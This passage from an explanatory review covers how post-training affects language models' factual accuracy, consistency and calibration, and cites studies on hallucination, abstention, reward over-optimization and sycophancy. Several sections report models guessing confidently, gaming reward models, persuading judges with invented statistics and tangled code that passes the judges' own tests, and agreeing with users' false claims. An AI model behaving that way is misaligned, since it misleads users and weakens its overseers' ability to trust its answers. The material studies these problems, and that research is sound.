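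The largest of these gains are probably overstated, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. When GPT-4o-mini is wrong about a fact, F-DPO trains the other model to make the same mistake, and the grading counts it as an improvement. On TruthfulQA, which has independent answers, Qwen2.5-14B picked the one correct option on 58.5% of questions after F-DPO, up from 50.0%. This improvement is real but much smaller than the ninefold drop in errors that GPT-4o-mini recorded for the same model. The experiment also provides little evidence about human fact-checkers, since no person supplied any of the factual labels.

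### How fine-tuning can add errors

Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard procedure often made models state more false facts. One cause they identified was supervised fine-tuning on information that was new to the model. Example answers written by paid experts may therefore add to the problem, since they are likely to contain such information.

Gekhman and colleagues studied the effect in a controlled experiment the same year. They sorted factual questions by asking a model each one several times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. Fine-tuning on unknown facts made the model give wrong answers to other questions it had previously answered correctly.

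Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, and tested it on known facts that they had left out of the training. In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to memorise the unknown facts, and accuracy fell to 78%. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy on the left-out ones ended at about 96%, which shows that training on the unknown facts had caused the drop.

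One explanation, which predates the experiment, is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it has the fact, because the labeller supplies answers the model lacks. If so, any unknown fact should do about the same harm. Another possibility is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, in which case the harm should grow with the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, interference, in which a new fact disturbs the stored facts whose internal representations overlap with its own.

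The researchers tested these explanations with invented facts about places that had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes for names. After the model learned that Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities like Milan. Facts about the places with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when the team added a million of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model forgets because it runs out of room, and it suggests that interference causes most of the forgetting.

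The bluffing explanation may still hold for facts the model never learned. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had taught the model to invent birthdays for people whose real ones it had never learned, that test would have shown no change.

Their experiments also suggest two remedies. If the aim is only to teach a format or a style, a developer can update just the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The Qwen model trained this way learned only 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the left-out ones. If the new facts matter, the developer can add a penalty for moving away from a snapshot of the model taken after one pass through the known facts. This works much like the KL penalty in RLHF. With this penalty, the model learned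 the new facts nearly as well as before, and its accuracy on the left-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

Realistic training data did less harm. The team fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on facts outside the training set fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level. With the snapshot penalty, it ended 3.1 points above that level, and a model acting as judge also rated the answers slightly better (52.3% against 50.5% without the penalty). The penalty therefore looks like a precaution with little downside, though all of these figures come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

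### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked three language models what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the models output "I don't know". Pretraining explains why a model has gaps in its knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess to fill those gaps because of how developers test them.

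Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use such tests to choose between training methods and model versions, so over time they favor models that guess, even if nobody wants that.

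A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Published scores reflect this incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking the two by accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, the model that guessed.

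Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each test question, which they call an open rubric. They tried this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under the usual scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer would have reason to reject it. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

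The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the rule was to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

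This experiment didn't retrain any models, so it shows that the tests reward guessing but not that better tests would reduce it. *KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on factual questions, found that a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all other responses raised accuracy but made models stop abstaining, and they still hallucinated often. This is what we would expect from the argument, and the automatic checks now common in post-training often use this kind of reward.

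Models also seem to have the information they need to abstain sensibly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on four-option questions with no way to abstain, and the model got 63.7% right. The study then let it abstain. Confidence was by far the strongest predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of alternatives such as question difficulty.

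Guessing can't explain every error, though. Besides the car-wash question, Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of similar scientists. The model read a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, it had to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions. Many of the models that chose wrongly gave the right answer when asked about the relevant facts separately. Giving credit for "I don't know" would prevent few of these errors unless the model also detected its own uncertainty.

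Human feedback can avoid the flaw in the tests, because a labeller can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident invention. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility when it trained InstructGPT. Kalai and colleagues accept that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a developer who collects labellers' judgements and then chooses the final model by its accuracy score may lose some of the benefit of that feedback.

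### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If tests should penalise errors, training presumably could too. The simplest version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Results so far suggest that this can cut errors sharply but is hard to control.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. As the reward rose to 0.3, the share of questions that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got wrong fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model also declined 41% of the questions, and its share of correct answers may have fallen from as much as 67.5% to 48.7%. It may therefore have lost as many as 19 right answers for roughly every 22 errors it avoided. That is a good trade for a doctor who would act on a wrong answer, but not for a student who wants a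 hint. At the same reward, IBM's smaller Granite model declined every question.

On open-ended questions, the same training failed for the opposite reason. The models almost never answered "I don't know" on their own, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces.

Granite's collapse into abstention came from the way training compares answers. As with Olmo 3, each answer's score is compared with the average for its group. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". If only correct answers score points, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the average is −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above it and the errors 0.25 below, so training makes abstention more likely. Many groups look like this early in training, so the model can learn to abstain before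 it has learned to find the answer.

Once the model abstains every time, all eight answers earn 0, so training on the reward can't make it start answering again. *KARL* observed this collapse with a fixed reward for abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the collapse mathematically, argues that the KL penalty may fail to reverse it, and calls its results "the dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. That proposal is about how to grade a finished model, and a good grading rule can still be a bad reward for training.

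The proposed fixes separate finding an answer from deciding whether to give it. In one approach, the model answers every question and states its confidence, and training rewards it both for being right and for stating a confidence close to the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Closeness is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01. Training therefore always encourages the model to try to answer, and users can decide how much confidence is enough.

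Another approach keeps the simple reward and adds abstention afterwards. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) compared rewards with and without a penalty for errors, using reasoning models with a strict limit on the length of their work. Models trained with the penalty gave fewer correct answers and more often ran out of space before submitting anything, which avoided the penalty. It worked better to train the model to solve problems first and set the threshold for answering when the model is used.

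### How often current models are wrong

Hallucination rates for commercial models vary widely, partly because testers divide by different totals. The website Live in the Future lists rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, so the 86% only makes sense as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 would then have answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, and abstained on about 6%.

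On this reading, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. GPT-5.5 guessed about six times in seven and Claude Opus 4.7 about one time in three. These figures come from a secondary source, and developers have since released newer models, so they are a better guide to the size of the differences between models than to how any current product behaves.

The wording of an answer does little to help users spot these guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Some questions left out what they were referring to, so the model had to assume something to answer. It stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers.

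None of these rates can be attributed precisely to human feedback, because commercial models also differ in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. Some may abstain much more often simply because their developers rewarded it. Measuring the effect of feedback requires comparing the same model with and without it, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI found a large gain, but it started from a base model that often failed to answer the question at all. Chaduvula and colleagues started from models that were already assistants and found that another round of ordinary preference training left the average error rate unchanged.

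## Do answers become more consistent when a question is repeated or reworded?

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike when the same question is repeated, in some models much more alike. It does less to prevent answers from changing because the user reworded the question, the conversation ran over several turns, or the server running the model was busy. Researchers measure these four kinds of inconsistency separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

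### Asking the same question again

Researchers measure how much a model's answers vary by asking the same question several times, grouping the answers that match and counting the groups. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. All ten answers matched on 2 questions (1%) for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and on 57 (28.5%) for the tuned version. Liu uses "tax" to mean this loss of variety, not a fall in test scores.

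The effect varies between models. The same test gave 5.5% for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1% for a tuned Mistral model and 0.5% for Tülu 3. Liu also tested Zephyr, which its developers built on Mistral, at three stages of training. All ten answers matched on 0 of the 200 questions for the base model, 3 after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the loss, but a difference of five questions is weak evidence for that.

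The matching was also crude. Liu's program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters, so it would probably have treated two sentences that differed only in "G12C" and "G12D" as the same answer, and two good paraphrases as different ones. When Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200, the tuned Qwen model's share of uniform answers fell from 32% to 8% in a check on 50 questions, but a run on 200 questions put it at 33.5% for the longer answers. The results seem reliable on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

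Raising the temperature only partly reverses the loss of variety. When Liu sampled five answers to each of 50 questions, all five matched on 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and still matched on 38% at 1.5.

Repeating the same answer is a fault when a task calls for random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared how well base and tuned models draw at random from stated probabilities. It measured error as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn a model's output into the requested mix. The errors of tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 larger, respectively, than those of their base versions, which weren't reliable either. For a fair coin, an extra error of 0.34 would turn a 50–50 split into 84–16.

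### Different answers at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. The company sent a tuned Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

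The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its calculations, which can slightly change the results. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the text. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no text passes between them.

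Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The change makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same result with another program for running models. Fifty trials of one prompt set produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every test produced a single output in deterministic mode.

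Human feedback can't fix the arithmetic. At most, it might make near-ties rarer by separating the leading candidates.

### Rewording the question

Researchers measure sensitivity to wording by writing several paraphrases of a question, comparing the answers in pairs and averaging the agreement. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by a team from Capital One and the University of Maryland, applied this method to systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a model. The team used five paraphrases per question and turned off random sampling. A language model judged whether the answers in each pair conveyed the same information.

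With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, answers to paraphrases of the same question agreed 77.8% of the time. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, agreement rose to 88.5%. So about half of the disagreement came from the search, which often found different documents for different wordings, and the rest came from the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

Ordinary tuning may not make models less sensitive to rewording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found the chat version more sensitive to paraphrase. However, its measure is the variation between paraphrases as a share of all variation. If the variation between paraphrases is 1 and the variation among repeated answers to one wording is 3, the share is 25%. If tuning reduces only the second figure, to 1, the share rises to 50%, even though rewording the question matters no more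 than before. This effect could explain some of the chat model's higher score.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also reward consistency directly. The Capital One and Maryland team had its model give four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question and rewarded each answer for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. This reward doesn't require a known correct answer, but for short factual questions the team added a second reward for matching the correct answer. On the trivia questions, agreement rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exact matches with the correct answer rose from 56% to 77%.

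An experiment with a smaller Qwen model separated the two rewards.

| Reward | Exact match with the correct answer | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Each reward did better than the other on its own measure, and combining them beat both. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, the team trained the Llama model with only the consistency reward. Agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and a model acting as judge rated 78% of the answers correct, up from 74%. On a second set of long-answer questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate reference answers, lowered agreement on ELI5 to 40.8%.

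A model trained only for agreement can succeed by giving the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Adding an accuracy term to the loss prevented this. The Capital One and Maryland team used a small KL penalty to guard against the same problem where it had no accuracy reward.

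The consistency reward can also make the prose more uniform. The team measured similarity by shared words and short phrases, so an answer earned more for matching the others' wording as well as their content. On ELI5, the score for shared wording rose from 8.6 to 14.6. In a test with a reward based on similarity of meaning, the answers agreed about as well in content and shared less wording, but training took more computing power.

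*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to one kind of irrelevant wording, a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. The model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when the question begins with "I like answer A", where A is 5. A variant trains the model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, match those for the plain question.

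Both methods made models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, follow wrong suggestions less often, and neither lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally gave worse results, which is one reason to use the model's own answers. But if the model's answer is wrong even without the suggestion, training teaches it to repeat that error more reliably.

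Some cues, such as a patient's remark about an allergy, should change the answer. But according to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues deserve attention.

### Long conversations

Answers are least consistent when a user reveals a request bit by bit. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages supply the numbers one at a time. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per condition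 on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

They measured a model's ability separately from its unreliability. For each instruction, they scored every run from 0 to 100. Ability, which they call aptitude, is the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that scores 100 in eight of ten runs and 0 in the other two gets 100 for both measures. A model that scores 0 in every run gets 0 for both.

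Average performance fell by 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. Ability fell by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. Performance fell even though the models had more chances to succeed in the split conversations, which ended as soon as any attempt was correct. Two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

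To check that the splitting hadn't lost information, the researchers also sent all the pieces in one message, as a list. The models kept 95% of their original performance on average. This also tests rewording, and smaller models did worse on it, with the three weakest keeping between 86% and 92%.

For two OpenAI models, the researchers tried repeating the user's earlier messages. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

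| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Reminders recovered only part of the loss, because the model's own wrong attempts were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers. Users may therefore get better answers by opening a new conversation and putting all the requirements in the first message.

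Lowering the temperature helped much less in split conversations than with a single message. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, unreliability fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In the split conversations, it stayed at around 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Small early differences, including those from rounding, can change the rest of a conversation.

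The turns themselves cause only part of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the same design to systems that search documents, using 750 questions that require several facts. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs stayed about as good. For some systems, however, much of the loss already appeared when the reworded clues were given in one message.

Laban and colleagues didn't compare base and tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning causes the problem. Later work suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common kind of training, contributes. *ICPO* (2026) found that it made models overconfident when instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. Adding incomplete prompts to the training and adjusting the reward to suit them improved results in multi-turn conversations by 75% on average. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn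 Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trains models on whole simulated conversations and rewards them for holding back an answer as well as for answering correctly.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Researchers can also measure calibration from repeated samples. They treat the share of samples that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. Suppose we ask a model 200 questions many times each, before and after tuning, and get these invented results.

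| Model | Questions | Confidence | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 easier ones | 90% | 90 |
| Base | 100 harder ones | 60% | 60 |
| Tuned | All 200 | 95% | 156 |

The base model is perfectly calibrated. The tuned model answers 78% of questions correctly, compared with 75% for the base model, but its confidence is 17 points too high. A user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence gets 10 errors in 100 answers from the base model and 44 in 200 from the tuned one.

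In the best-known real case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that tuning can worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

Newer open models show the same pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Among three stages of Zephyr, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

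Their explanation is based on the loss used in pretraining. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a set of two-choice questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should therefore make this correction if the model can learn it easily. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss.

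A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. If the favourite is right 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, a model that picks each in those proportions scores 0.52 points on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always picks the favourite scores 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time, unless something such as a KL penalty counteracts it.

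Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. On school mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly more common than the others, so the model was underconfident.

The chat format may also contribute. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so the format's effect on calibration was unclear.

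Developers can repair some of the damage afterwards with temperature scaling, one of the methods tested in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). They choose the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on a set of test questions. For a question with two possible answers, a temperature of about 2.3 turns 95% confidence into 78%, the right average for the tuned model in the table. But because the tuned model has the same confidence on every question, scaling would give them all 78% and can't restore the base model's distinction between easier and harder questions.

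### A weaker warning of error

This loss matters to anyone who checks a model's answer by repeating the question. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, gives an answer a higher suspicion score when repeated samples vary more in meaning. Tan and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but 36% to 54% of the time when the model repeated the same error in every sample.

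That test included only tuned models, so it doesn't show what tuning added. Liu's comparison suggests that tuning can move many questions into the group where the method fails.

Other signals remain more useful. Liu measured how evenly the model spread its probability across possible tokens at each step of a single answer. On the TruthfulQA questions with uniform answers, this identified the wrong answer in a pair only about 60% of the time, but on school mathematics it reached 72%. Keeping only the least uncertain half of the mathematics answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half raised it to 96%, so the uncertainty measure may have added little there.

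A second model can help detect repeated errors because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered science questions. The detector scored 79% at picking out repeated errors, and 87% when they added the internal states of a Qwen model reading the same answers.

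## What happens when judges prefer the wrong answer?

Asking a model the same question again can't expose an error it makes every time, so a judge has to notice the error while reading the answer. Training leaves the error in place if judges miss it, and makes it more common if they prefer the answer that contains it.

### What raters notice and what they miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what an overall rating measures. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four tuned models. Crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

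The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and texts that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Tuning a model on such ratings would discourage refusals more than falsehoods.

The crowdworkers also agreed less about facts (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A refusal is easy to see, but confirming a fact takes a search. They were instructed to use Google or Wikipedia, but their pay implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair of texts. They earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour.

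Crowdworkers sometimes judged a text's accuracy by something other than its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these off-topic texts as false more often than the others, even though they were no less accurate. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, and that it influences each separate judgement.

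To test the effect of tone, the researchers added hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the models' answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
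| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They marked errors about half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.) The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three texts. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive texts.

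Assertive texts also got better overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. If raters do reward confidence, they add to the incentive to guess, which accuracy tests already create. Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

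Raters still miss errors in the output of newer models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and individual raters judged 75.1% of them correctly. The study didn't vary the tone of the answers, so it didn't test the earlier finding about assertiveness. Raters may also prefer familiar wording (typicality bias), but that affects variety more than accuracy.

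### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model copies its raters' judgments imperfectly, and tuning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers' true quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

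The standard experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It trained ordinary reward models on the gold model's preferences, then tuned language models to score well on the ordinary ones. It tracked both the ordinary and gold scores as the language models moved away from their starting points.

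If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score follows

*R* = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its training data. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, the true score rises and falls like this:

| KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | about 0 |

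In the experiments, the ordinary reward model's score didn't fall and eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress even as the answers got worse. A KL penalty keeps the model from moving too far, but it doesn't show where the peak is. *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let the team predict the peak for other sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that later researchers often didn't study how far developers can safely optimize a model using a given set of preference data.

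DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a tuned model's answers to human-written ones, and the same formula fitted the results well. Models can seem better by writing longer answers, so the team tried correcting for length during training. This didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

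The gold-model experiments measure how a reward model departs from a judge that is right by definition, so they can't show what happens when the judge is wrong.

### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test whether tuning makes answers correct or only makes them look correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

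The team tuned small models, with about 7 billion parameters, using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a common source of preference data. For programming, they watched people check code and found that most people typically write two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for that problem and 0 if not.

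Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced the work. In all three setups, the judges approved the work more often after tuning, but the models were right barely more often than before.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before tuning | Wrong answers approved, after tuning |
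|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setup, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers.

The judges were still careful. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after tuning, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before tuning, a model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics or quotations that the readers found persuasive. The tuned model's faulty programs were more tangled,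 so the programmers relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case the tuned model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed every test the judge wrote.

Wen and colleagues also tuned models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the team had designed that reward to miss the same errors the judges missed. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because many developers use this kind of data. It also fits the finding on assertive text, though the team didn't vary tone separately. The results might differ with larger models, or if judges had an hour instead of three minutes.

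### How tuning can increase sycophancy

Judges may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and preference training often makes this worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why, using the formula for the RLHF optimum, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(*r*/β).

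Suppose a user states that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before tuning, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1), or 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, it agrees 65% of the time. If the reward model instead scores correction half a point higher, agreement falls to 8% at β = 0.5.

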